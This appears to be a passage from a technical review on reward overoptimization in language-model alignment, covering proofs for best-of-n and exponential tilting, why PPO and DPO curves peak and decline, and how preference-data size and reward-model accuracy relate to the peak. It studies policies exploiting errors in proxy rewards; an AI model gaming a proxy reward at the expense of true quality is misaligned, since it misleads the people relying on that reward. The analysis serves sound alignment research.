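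Let w(r) be the factor by which the method multiplies the probability of a response with proxy reward r. It increases with r for both exponential tilting and best-of-n. Gold reward falls below the baseline only if its covariance with w(r) under the base policy is negative, so the proof has to show that this covariance is never negative.

Consider only the responses with one particular error e. Their proxy reward is g + e, so higher gold means higher proxy reward and a larger factor. For any two of these responses, with gold rewards g and g′,

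(g − g′) · (w(g + e) − w(g′ + e)) ≥ 0.

The average of this product over independently drawn pairs is twice the covariance between gold and the factor, so the covariance is zero or positive among responses with the same error.

The covariance over all responses is the sum of two parts. The first is the average of the covariances within each level of error, which cannot be negative. The second is the covariance, across levels of error, between the average gold reward and the average factor. If error and gold are independent, average gold reward is the same at every level, so the second part is zero. The total is therefore never negative, and gold reward never falls below the baseline.

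The proof requires only that average gold reward be the same at every level of error, which is a weaker condition than full independence. It applies to each prompt separately, so it also holds for an average over prompts if each prompt meets this condition. Gold reward can fall below the baseline only if the second part is negative, meaning that the errors optimization favours tend to come with lower gold reward. This is directional error, and it is present in the base policy before any selection.

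### Why the proof does not cover PPO

PPO changes weights that all responses share, using a limited number of samples, so it does not multiply each response's probability by a fixed function of its proxy reward. Two responses with the same proxy reward can change in probability by different amounts, and a response can even become more common than another with a higher proxy reward.

Suppose the base policy gives four equally likely responses, one for each combination of a gold reward of 0 or 1 and an error of 0 or 2. Error and gold reward are independent, the average proxy reward is 1.5 and the average gold reward is 0.5. Training might settle on the response with a gold reward of 0 and an error of 2, perhaps because it sampled that response early and often. Proxy reward would then rise to 2 while gold reward fell to 0. Best-of-n and exponential tilting cannot produce this result, because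 they always favour the response with a proxy reward of 3, which has a gold reward of 1, over the one with a proxy reward of 2.

Razin and colleagues show the same difference between methods. They prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training.

The proof would apply to PPO with a KL penalty if training reached the ideal solution, which is an exponential tilt. In practice, a PPO curve may fall below the baseline because of directional error in the proxy, the path that training took, or both. This weakens the inference from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies and Laidlaw and colleagues' language model, because reinforcement learning produced both declines.

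### What each shape rules out

The following table applies when gold reward has no upper limit. If there is a limit, gold reward eventually levels off there even with a perfect proxy.

| Gold curve | Independent error, best-of-n | Independent error, exponential tilting | Error that depends on gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises more slowly than proxy reward | Tail lighter than exponential, such as normal noise | Any noise for which the tilt exists | Possible |
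| Plateau | Exponential tail, such as Gumbel noise | Impossible | Possible |
| Peak, then a return to the baseline | Heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than gold's | Impossible | Possible |
| Fall below the baseline | Impossible | Impossible | Required |

The best-of-n entries describe what happens as n grows without limit. Over a finite range of n, rare errors of one fixed size can also produce a temporary decline, as in the example with equal bonuses.

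As the tilting column shows, independent error cannot cause any decline in gold reward under exponential tilting. A peak on a true tilted path is therefore evidence of dependence, even if gold reward never falls below the baseline. This test is hard to run on a finite pool of responses, because strong tilting eventually just returns the pool's highest-scoring member, as best-of-n does.

Few published best-of-n curves clearly fall below the baseline. The clearest cases are three reward models tested by Gui and colleagues, which lowered accuracy on programming problems from the first extra sample. Independent error cannot explain those losses, so they show that directional error occurs. They don't show that it causes peaks, because the curves had no peak.

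Gao and colleagues describe gold reward that declines after its peak, but they describe no best-of-n curve that crosses the baseline. Their formula puts the crossing at twice the peak's distance from the initial policy, so gold reward could have fallen to the baseline within 60,000 samples only if it had peaked by about 32 samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used the reward model OASST to select answers on GSM8K. For several base policies, accuracy first rose above the base policy's and then fell as n grew. Jain and colleagues also report that ordinary best-of-n degrades past a critical number of samples. Heavy-tailed independent error could in principle produce such declines as long as accuracy stayed above the baseline, so the shape of these curves does not show whether the error was independent.

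Huang and colleagues also show how much the effect of proxy errors depends on their pattern. They prove that the loss from these errors is at most on the order of √(n · ε²), where ε² is the mean squared error under the base policy. For any given n and error size, some problem comes close to this limit. In their example, the errors fall on rare responses that best-of-n returns only when n is large. Normally distributed noise can have the same mean squared error without ever making gold reward fall.

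### Evidence that errors depend on gold

A more direct test is to compare the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers. If the error is independent of correctness, the two distributions differ only by a shift. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, made this comparison with six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 responses per problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but with most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is evidence that the error depends on correctness.

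It also matters for the shape of the curve. Yano and colleagues show that if both groups have normally distributed scores, the higher average of the correct answers makes accuracy rise at first. But if the incorrect answers have a larger standard deviation, they eventually provide nearly all of the highest scores, and accuracy falls to zero. Their estimate of the number of samples at which the best incorrect score typically catches up is

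exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives about seven samples. Accuracy eventually falls below the single-sample rate even though every distribution is light-tailed, so even the worst decline does not require heavy tails. The forecast of zero accuracy assumes that the scores stay normal far into the tail, which the data cannot confirm.

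Kwa and colleagues give an example in which reducing a proxy's error limits how much gold reward selection can gain. Gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a variance of 4. If the two are independent, the average gold reward of the selected responses rises without limit as the selection threshold increases. If the error is then removed from every response whose gold reward is above 1 or below −1, the proxy becomes more accurate and remains unbiased at every level of gold reward. However, the average no longer rises without limit, because mediocre responses can still benefit from large positive errors and the best responses cannot.

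In this example, gold reward peaks at about 0.74, dips to about 0.31 and then climbs slowly toward 1, not back to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the responses that still have errors, those with gold reward near 1 need the smallest error in their favor to pass a high threshold, so they eventually make up nearly all the responses that pass. Gold reward stays above the baseline, as the proof requires, because average gold reward is 0 at every level of error.

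### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a common way for error to depend on gold. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off between attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because any resources still spent on those attributes could raise the proxy instead.

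Their example is a system that recommends content. Gold reward is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and revenue and engagement at 1 each, for a gold reward of 16. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement raises gold reward to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Continuing until diversity and well-being reach zero lowers it to 14.1, below the starting point.

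The proxy's error here is minus the sum of the omitted attributes. Past the peak, the error grows because optimization uses up diversity and well-being, and the same loss lowers gold reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gold reward eventually falls below any given level if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and extreme changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable.

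A reply under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls this result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that improving one attribute always takes resources from the others. But some changes improve several attributes at once. For example, a clearer answer can be both more accurate and easier to read.

The decline requires this trade-off. If the omitted attributes vary independently of the included ones, selecting for the included ones leaves the omitted ones unchanged on average, and gold reward rises as much as proxy reward. Even then, the error depends on gold reward, because a response with high omitted attributes has both a higher gold reward and a more negative error. Dependence between the error and gold reward is therefore necessary but not sufficient for gold reward to fall below the baseline under best-of-n or tilting.

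## Direct alignment methods, where no separate proxy is trained

Direct alignment methods train no separate reward model. The policy itself supplies the proxy reward, so there is no fixed proxy whose errors could explain a peak in gold reward. Gold reward still rises and then falls under these methods. SLiC was the first modern method of this kind, according to Lambert, but DPO made the approach popular because it needs less computing power than reinforcement learning and is easier to implement.

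### The reward implied by a policy

DPO starts from the formula for exponential tilting, π(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where p₀ is the base policy and π the tilted one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/p₀(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Reward-model training uses only such differences. A developer can therefore replace the reward with the first term, β · log(π(y)/p₀(y)), and train the policy directly on preference pairs. This term is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that have become more likely than under the base policy and negative for those that have become less likely. With β = 0.1, a response whose probability has doubled has an implicit reward of about 0.07.

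In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the loss of each of the three main methods as the average of a convex function g(m) over the preference pairs. Here m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

| Method | g(m) | Behaviour as the margin m grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | Keeps falling, ever more slowly |
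| IPO | (m − 1)² | Falls until m = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Falls to zero at m = 1 and stays there |

### Why implicit reward and KL divergence coincide

The implicit reward for a response y is β · log(π(y)/p₀(y)). The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of log(π(y)/p₀(y)) over the policy's own responses, so the average implicit reward over those responses is β times the KL divergence. For a given β, the proxy reward is therefore proportional to the amount of optimization, and plotting gold reward against either gives the same curve, apart from the scale of the horizontal axis.

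With PPO, policies with the same KL divergence can have different proxy rewards, which let Gao and colleagues show that the extra proxy reward under a KL penalty was error. DPO does not allow this comparison because, at a given β, any two policies with the same KL divergence have the same average implicit reward, even if one produces much better responses. The curve alone therefore cannot show whether gold reward fell because the policy moved too far or because the implicit reward was wrong.

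Shifting the scores so that the base policy averages zero does not help. The average implicit reward under the base policy is −β KL(p₀‖π), so the gain over the base policy is β[KL(π‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖π)]. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the same expression for exponential tilting, and it applies here because every policy is an exponential tilt of the base policy by its own implicit reward.

The general covariance condition for a peak still holds. A response's log probability changes in proportion to the change in its implicit reward, so gold reward peaks when further training stops raising the implicit reward of better responses more than that of worse ones. Checking which responses are gaining requires samples from the current policy, but direct alignment methods usually train on a fixed set of pairs.

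The earlier proof about the baseline applies to DPO, though not to PPO. If a DPO policy's gold reward falls below the baseline, the errors in its implicit reward must depend on gold reward. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the implicit reward only describes what the policy does.

### The measured curves

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on example summaries, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They used seven values of β for each method and model size. Their gold reward was the win rate, the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

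For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The policies with the loosest constraints usually did best after only 25% of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise. The evidence for a peak is that the same rise and fall appeared across many runs. DPO and SLiC also showed this pattern with another model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

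IPO declined less than the other methods, with little or no decline for the largest model, and generally reached a lower KL divergence at the same β. This fits the IPO loss, which penalizes margins above one, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues found that a larger proxy delayed the peak but a larger policy hardly moved it. A larger DPO model is both a larger policy and a larger proxy, so this comparison does not show which role delayed the decline.

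The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues fits these win rates better than a quadratic in KL does. But a quadratic in √KL, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the PPO formula. The PPO formula's advantage over the quadratic in KL therefore mainly supports using √KL as the horizontal axis, and does not show that DPO and PPO decline for the same reason.

Researchers often vary β to vary the amount of optimization, expecting a smaller β to let the policy move further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this expectation can fail. The value of β also multiplies the gradient that drives each update, so training with a very small β hardly moves the policy at all. If updates become negligible once the gradient for a pair drops below a tolerance τ, the difference in log ratios between the chosen and rejected responses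 ends at

log(β/τ − 1)/β

when β is above 2τ, and at zero otherwise. This expression is largest at about β = 4.6τ. In runs with Qwen3-4B at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.0005 the policy stayed close to the base policy. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting win rates against the measured KL divergence.

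### What preference pairs leave undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward within each pair, and a dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues treat the log ratio log(π(y)/p₀(y)) of every possible response as an unknown, and each preference pair as a row of a matrix, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. The matrix has far more columns than rows, so it is rank-deficient, and many different sets of log ratios give the same differences and therefore the same loss.

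Their example has one prompt and three responses. The dataset compares the first two responses twice, with each winning once, and never compares the third with anything. If the first two were equally likely under the base policy, the DPO loss is lowest when they are equally likely under the trained policy. That policy could give each of them half the time, or it could give each of them 0.5% of the time and the third response 99% of the time. The third response's probability can be arbitrarily close to 100% without raising the loss.

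The problem does not depend on the contradiction, which just makes the example simple. Suppose the only comparison favours the first response over the second, all three responses start out equally likely, and we use IPO with β = 0.5. The loss is zero whenever the first response is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. One such policy gives the first response 88% of the time and the second 12%. Another keeps the same ratio but gives the third response 99% of the time.

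As in the earlier three-response example, suppose the first response has a gold reward of 0.90 and the second 0.60. The policy that never gives the third response earns 0.86. The policy that nearly always gives it earns 0.40 if the third response's gold reward is 0.40, and 0.95 if it is 0.95. In every case, the proxy ranks the training pair correctly and the loss is zero.

A comparison between two responses constrains their implicit rewards relative to each other, but not relative to the implicit reward of a third response outside the dataset. An error in the implicit reward can therefore lie in a direction that the data do not constrain. The policy can change along this direction without changing the loss, and whether gold reward then rises or falls depends on responses outside the dataset.

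A separate reward model has the same gap in its training data, since its loss also uses only differences within pairs. With PPO, though, a developer can inspect the reward model's scores for new responses before or during optimization. In a direct alignment method, any arbitrary values that training assigns to unseen responses immediately become part of the policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a related example that produces a full rise and fall. A prompt has four possible responses, and there are two candidate reward functions. With ten preference pairs, the example has these values:

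| Response | Base probability | Reward if B is best | Reward if C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If the ten pairs come from the base policy, there is about a 12% chance that none of them contains B or C. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and DPO may learn the one in which C is best. The resulting policy depends on which function DPO learns and on β, and its gold reward also depends on which function is true.

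| 1/β | KL divergence | Gold reward if C is best | Gold reward if B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Each row describes a single policy, with one KL divergence and one average implicit reward. If C is best, gold reward rises throughout. If B is best, gold reward rises slightly while the policy shifts from D to A, which increases reward under both functions. It then collapses as the policy shifts to C. The amount of optimization and the fit to the data are the same in both cases.

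### Where the probability goes during training

The rank-deficiency argument shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Suppose a policy stored a separate adjustable number for each response and made the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The loss on a pair would then depend only on the numbers for its two responses, and gradient descent would not change the numbers for unseen responses. With the two contradictory comparisons, the policy would stay where it started. Unseen responses can gain much more probability in a language model because all responses share the same weights, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses.

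Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small tree-shaped problem. At each step the policy chooses one of three branches, much as a language model chooses the next token. They first trained a recurrent neural network on three demonstrated paths, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single preference between two of them. At each of three values of β, all three methods moved substantial probability to a few paths outside the training data. With IPO and SLiC, the paths in the preference pair could lose most of their probability. Repeated DPO runs ended with different distributions, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions. The problem has no gold reward, so the experiment can't show whether quality declined.

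The same shift occurs in language models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on dialogue preferences could make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, even as the margin between them improved. Probability concentrated on other outputs in which the model was already confident. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this drop in both probabilities likelihood collapse.

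Some drop in the likelihood of preferred responses is normal, however. Developers usually fine-tune the base policy on these responses before DPO, so the responses resemble the base policy's samples. Their average implicit reward is then roughly −β times the KL divergence from p₀ to π, which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this divergence and again found a rise followed by a fall. Preferred responses therefore become less likely both while the policy improves and while it gets worse.

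Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a separate reward model to estimate how often each policy would beat competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo on 433 prompts. The best policies did not have the highest likelihood for preferred responses or the widest likelihood margin between preferred and rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very wide margins were associated with worse performance after about 1,000 training steps.

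They also tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when those tokens have similar probabilities. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at about the same time as the win probability. Their explanation is that training first narrows the probability gap between tokens from preferred responses and less likely alternatives, which makes the output more varied. Later, some alternatives, including irrelevant or nonsensical tokens, become more likely than the preferred tokens. This is indirect evidence about the direction of error because it concerns which tokens gain probability around the peak. Under a version of SLiC, however, entropy kept rising while the ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

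Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small β might make the problem worse. They interpret the model's output for each possible next token as an estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow. The value of a partial text is then β · log of the sum of exp(Q/β) over all next tokens, including tokens that never follow that text in the dataset. When β is small, this value is close to the largest Q, so one overestimated Q can determine it. This is their interpretation, and they do not measure the estimates directly.

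### Length as a direction of error

Rafailov and colleagues measured how strongly the implicit reward is related to response length. They sampled responses to held-out prompts from each DPO model and linearly regressed log(π(y)/p₀(y)) on the number of tokens. Length explained a much larger share of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. At every size, it explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move from the base policy, relies more on simple features such as length.

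The regression measures how closely the implicit reward follows length. This is not necessarily error, because a longer summary may be better and the regression includes no gold scores to test that. Part of the relationship also comes from how the log ratio is calculated. A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on the policy's own samples the expected contribution of each token is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher log ratios even if the policy has no bias toward length.

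As a more direct test, Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length while training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still peaked and then fell. They thought the correction might have made the decline worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model also had a lower win rate than the uncorrected one, although it did better on a measure that adjusts for length. Length bias therefore cannot fully explain the decline, unless the correction removed only part of that bias.

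Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and the average length of a model's output. The coefficients were −0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the larger one. The regressions compare individual responses from one model, while these correlations compare averages across checkpoints, so the two results are compatible. The correlations suggest that longer answers alone do not explain the peaks in their experiments.

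### Overfitting, coverage or a weak penalty

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) disputes the comparison with PPO. It attributes DPO's decline to overfitting on the training pairs and argues that reward overoptimization cannot arise without a reward model that scores newly generated responses.

Overfitting probably contributes when training lasts several epochs, but it does not easily explain a decline after a quarter of the first epoch, when the policy has seen no pair twice. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, provide further evidence that overfitting is not the full explanation. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared each with its initial version. DPO's win rate rose during the first few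 epochs and then dropped significantly. If overfitting to the pairs were the only problem, stopping at the lowest loss on held-out pairs should have selected the best checkpoint, but it did not.

The DPO loss is also a poor guide because it depends only on the product of β and the difference in log ratios. Kruzhilov points this out and shows that runs with nearly identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence. This may partly explain why Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between loss and win rate across their checkpoints, or between win rate and the accuracy of the implicit reward.

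Barla and colleagues instead blame poor coverage. In their theory, DPO is safe only if the dataset covers the responses of every policy that training might reach. They propose training several models on separate parts of the data and giving a response high probability only if all of the models do. With two or three models, the win rate rose and then levelled off rather than falling. This fits the rank-deficiency argument, because models trained on different pairs are likely to disagree about responses that the data do not constrain. But the combination could also work by staying closer to the base policy.

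Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace over-optimization to the missing KL penalty. Near the base policy, the loss contains a squared term that acts like a KL penalty, but the two match only if the pairs come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the squared term restrains only the responses that the base policy gave. Its gradient can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise the probability of others. They correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce, and report less decline, especially when β is small.

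They also cite a result that complicates the coverage explanation. Tang and colleagues compared methods that train on fixed data with methods that sample from the current policy. Performance declined at high KL divergence for both, and more so for the fixed-data methods. Differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap, though poor coverage could still cause some of the decline in both groups.

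Another explanation is that the loss becomes so flat that it does little to limit further drift. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this argument, which comes from the developers of TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference policy during training. The curvature of the DPO loss approaches zero as the margin grows, and at a margin of 5 it is less than 3% of its initial value.

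Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak even when it works as intended. If rewards lie within a range R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. A rare response with a mistakenly high reward can therefore come to make up most of the policy's outputs under the KL penalty, but not under the combined one. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds the second penalty by replacing the log ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm.

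They compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | Chi-squared win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The new method was far more robust than DPO to a small β and to longer training. But its best win rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher, well within the margin of error, and at β = 0.05 it too declined by the fourth epoch. It also stayed much closer to the base policy at the same β. The results could therefore mean that the method avoids harmful responses, or only that it optimizes less. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence.

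## Preference data, accuracy and the height of the peak

If the size of a proxy's errors explains the peak, gold reward should rise higher before it falls when the proxy is trained on more comparisons or is more accurate on a test. Training on more comparisons does raise the peak, quite predictably. Test accuracy predicts the peak less reliably, because two reward models can make the same number of mistakes on different responses.

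### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, split them into 300 pairs and had the gold model label each pair. They increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest all 1,000.

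To test each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n up to the full pool and recorded the highest average gold gain along the curve. They then fitted this height with a + b · f(M) for several functions f. With the smallest proxy, ten training-set sizes gave these values of R², the share of the variation that the fit explains:

| f(M) | Noise-free labels | Noisy labels |
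|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The noisy labels followed the gold model's preference only probabilistically, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The peak's height still grew with the logarithm of M.

The results for this proxy do not show which logarithmic form is right. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better than √log M under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. With noise-free labels, √log M has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy under exponential tilting, for example, its R² is 0.970, against 0.963 for log M. The two functions are hard to tell apart because, for M between 600 and 300,000, a straight line in one explains more than 99% of the variation in the other. Their predictions for larger datasets differ because each tenfold increase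 in data raises the peak by the same amount under log M, but by a little less each time under √log M.

More comparisons also meant more training steps in this experiment. Training made one pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest training set gave one update and the largest gave 500. Gao and colleagues had separated these factors in their own set-up. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass, but one pass through four times as many comparisons gave substantially more. New comparisons therefore seem to matter more than extra steps, although a proxy trained for only one update may be an exception.

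### Why the gain grows with a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues derive the logarithm from a simple model of selection. A large set of possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. A policy then sees the labels and picks a suitable response, while staying within a KL divergence of K from a base policy that ignores the rewards. Its average gold gain is at most

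σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit in K follows from the bound given earlier for normally distributed rewards, K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about responses outside these comparisons, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Let Z be the highest gold reward, measured from the mean, among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if that is higher. The gain cannot exceed the average of Z.

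For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · x) over these responses, where x is a response's gold reward minus the mean. Each term in the sum has an average of exp(t²σ²/2), so exp(tZ) has an average of at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average of tZ is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most

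log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the KL bound, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). The argument holds whether or not the labels are noisy.

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 770 responses. The policy draws a random subset of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. K determines the size of the subset. When both M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

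The theory fits the experiment only loosely. In the model, a comparison gives information only about its two responses, but none of the test responses in the experiment appeared in the training data, so the proxies had to generalize. The probability p is a crude stand-in for how well they did. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches about 8 nats, where the limit in M is lower than the limit in K only if pM is below about 1,500. For the limit in M to remain the lower one up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be about 0.005 or less. Aouad and colleagues fitted a and b freely and did not estimate p, so their results support the logarithmic shape more than the bound.

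### Scarce data alone gives a plateau

The bound limits how high gold reward can rise, but it does not imply that gold reward falls afterwards. Gold reward never falls on average in the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to approach the bound. Their proxy in that construction is the posterior mean, which scores each response by its average gold reward given all the comparison data.

If a policy picks responses using only the prompt and the comparison data, its expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, because each response's proxy score is the best estimate of its gold reward. Optimization raises the expected proxy reward until the policy always returns the highest-scoring suitable response. Expected gold reward rises by the same amount and then stays level.

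The covariance condition gives the same result. The posterior mean's errors may be large, but they are uncorrelated with the proxy reward, so the slope of gold against proxy, 1 − Cov(e, r)/Var(r), is one throughout. This holds on average over the gold rewards consistent with the data, so an individual dataset can still be misleading.

A small example shows what else a decline requires. Suppose the base policy has 100 equally likely responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The preference data consist of one comparison, which shows that response A is better than response B. One proxy scores each response by its posterior mean, which is 0.56 for A, −0.56 for B and 0 for the other 98. A second proxy gives the same scores, except that it gives 2 to response C, one of the 98 that were not compared.

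| Samples | Expected gold, posterior mean | Expected gold, C overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 69 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Both proxies are based on a single comparison, but only the second produces a peak. Its extra error is a high score for C that no evidence supports. C has average gold reward, so the decline ends at the baseline. Gold reward would fall below the baseline if the proxy had instead overrated a response that was worse than average.

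If the proxy were the posterior mean, exceeding the KL budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend would bring no benefit but do no harm. Overoptimization is a risk because developers instead fit one scoring function to the comparisons, without averaging over all the functions that fit. The fitted function can give extreme scores to responses unlike any in the data. More comparisons leave fewer such responses, so more data can raise the peak both by adding information and by removing unfounded scores. The experiment does not separate these effects.

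### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance on held-out pairs. Optimizing against proxies trained on fewer comparisons also raised gold reward little. Beyond that threshold, more data led to higher gold reward and a smaller decline, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The coefficients α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

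Gao and colleagues also tested a stronger version of the error-size explanation, the hypothesis that two proxies with the same validation loss (prediction error on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. If so, a developer could replace a large proxy with a smaller one trained on more data without losing robustness. They plotted validation loss against gold reward at 1,000 samples and found weak support for the hypothesis.

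Even strong support would not have shown that the direction of error is irrelevant. All the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model's labels on responses from the same policy, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. If so, a proxy with a lower loss would also make fewer harmful mistakes. Gold reward at 1,000 samples is also only one point on each curve, and that point may come before the peak for one proxy and after it for another.

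Rafailov and colleagues found even less connection between accuracy and win rate with direct alignment methods. Only IPO showed a weak positive relation, and this disappeared when they compared models of the same size, because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates.

### What accuracy predicts if errors are random

Under one assumption, accuracy is all a developer needs to know. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider the case in which gold reward and independent noise are both normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much gold reward rises for each unit of proxy reward. They solve the equations numerically, but there is a simple formula. If the proxy ranks a share a of random pairs correctly, the slope is

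cos²(πa).

An accuracy of 65% gives a slope of 0.21, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. At any n, the gain from best-of-n as a share of the gain with a perfect proxy is the square root of this slope, or 45%, 71% and 95% respectively. Higher accuracy therefore increases gold reward at every n, but the curve has no peak at any accuracy above 50%.

Wen and colleagues tested this prediction on real reward models. They trained ten models with 8 billion parameters on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. Some pairs were far from the predicted relation between accuracy and slope.

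Pairs with similar accuracy also had curves of different shapes, so the size of the error, as measured by accuracy, cannot explain the difference. Gold reward hardly fell as n grew when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell clearly for nearly every proxy when the gold standard was a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed. Wen and colleagues suggest that the errors in the second group were more complex than independent noise.

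### How well benchmarks predict results

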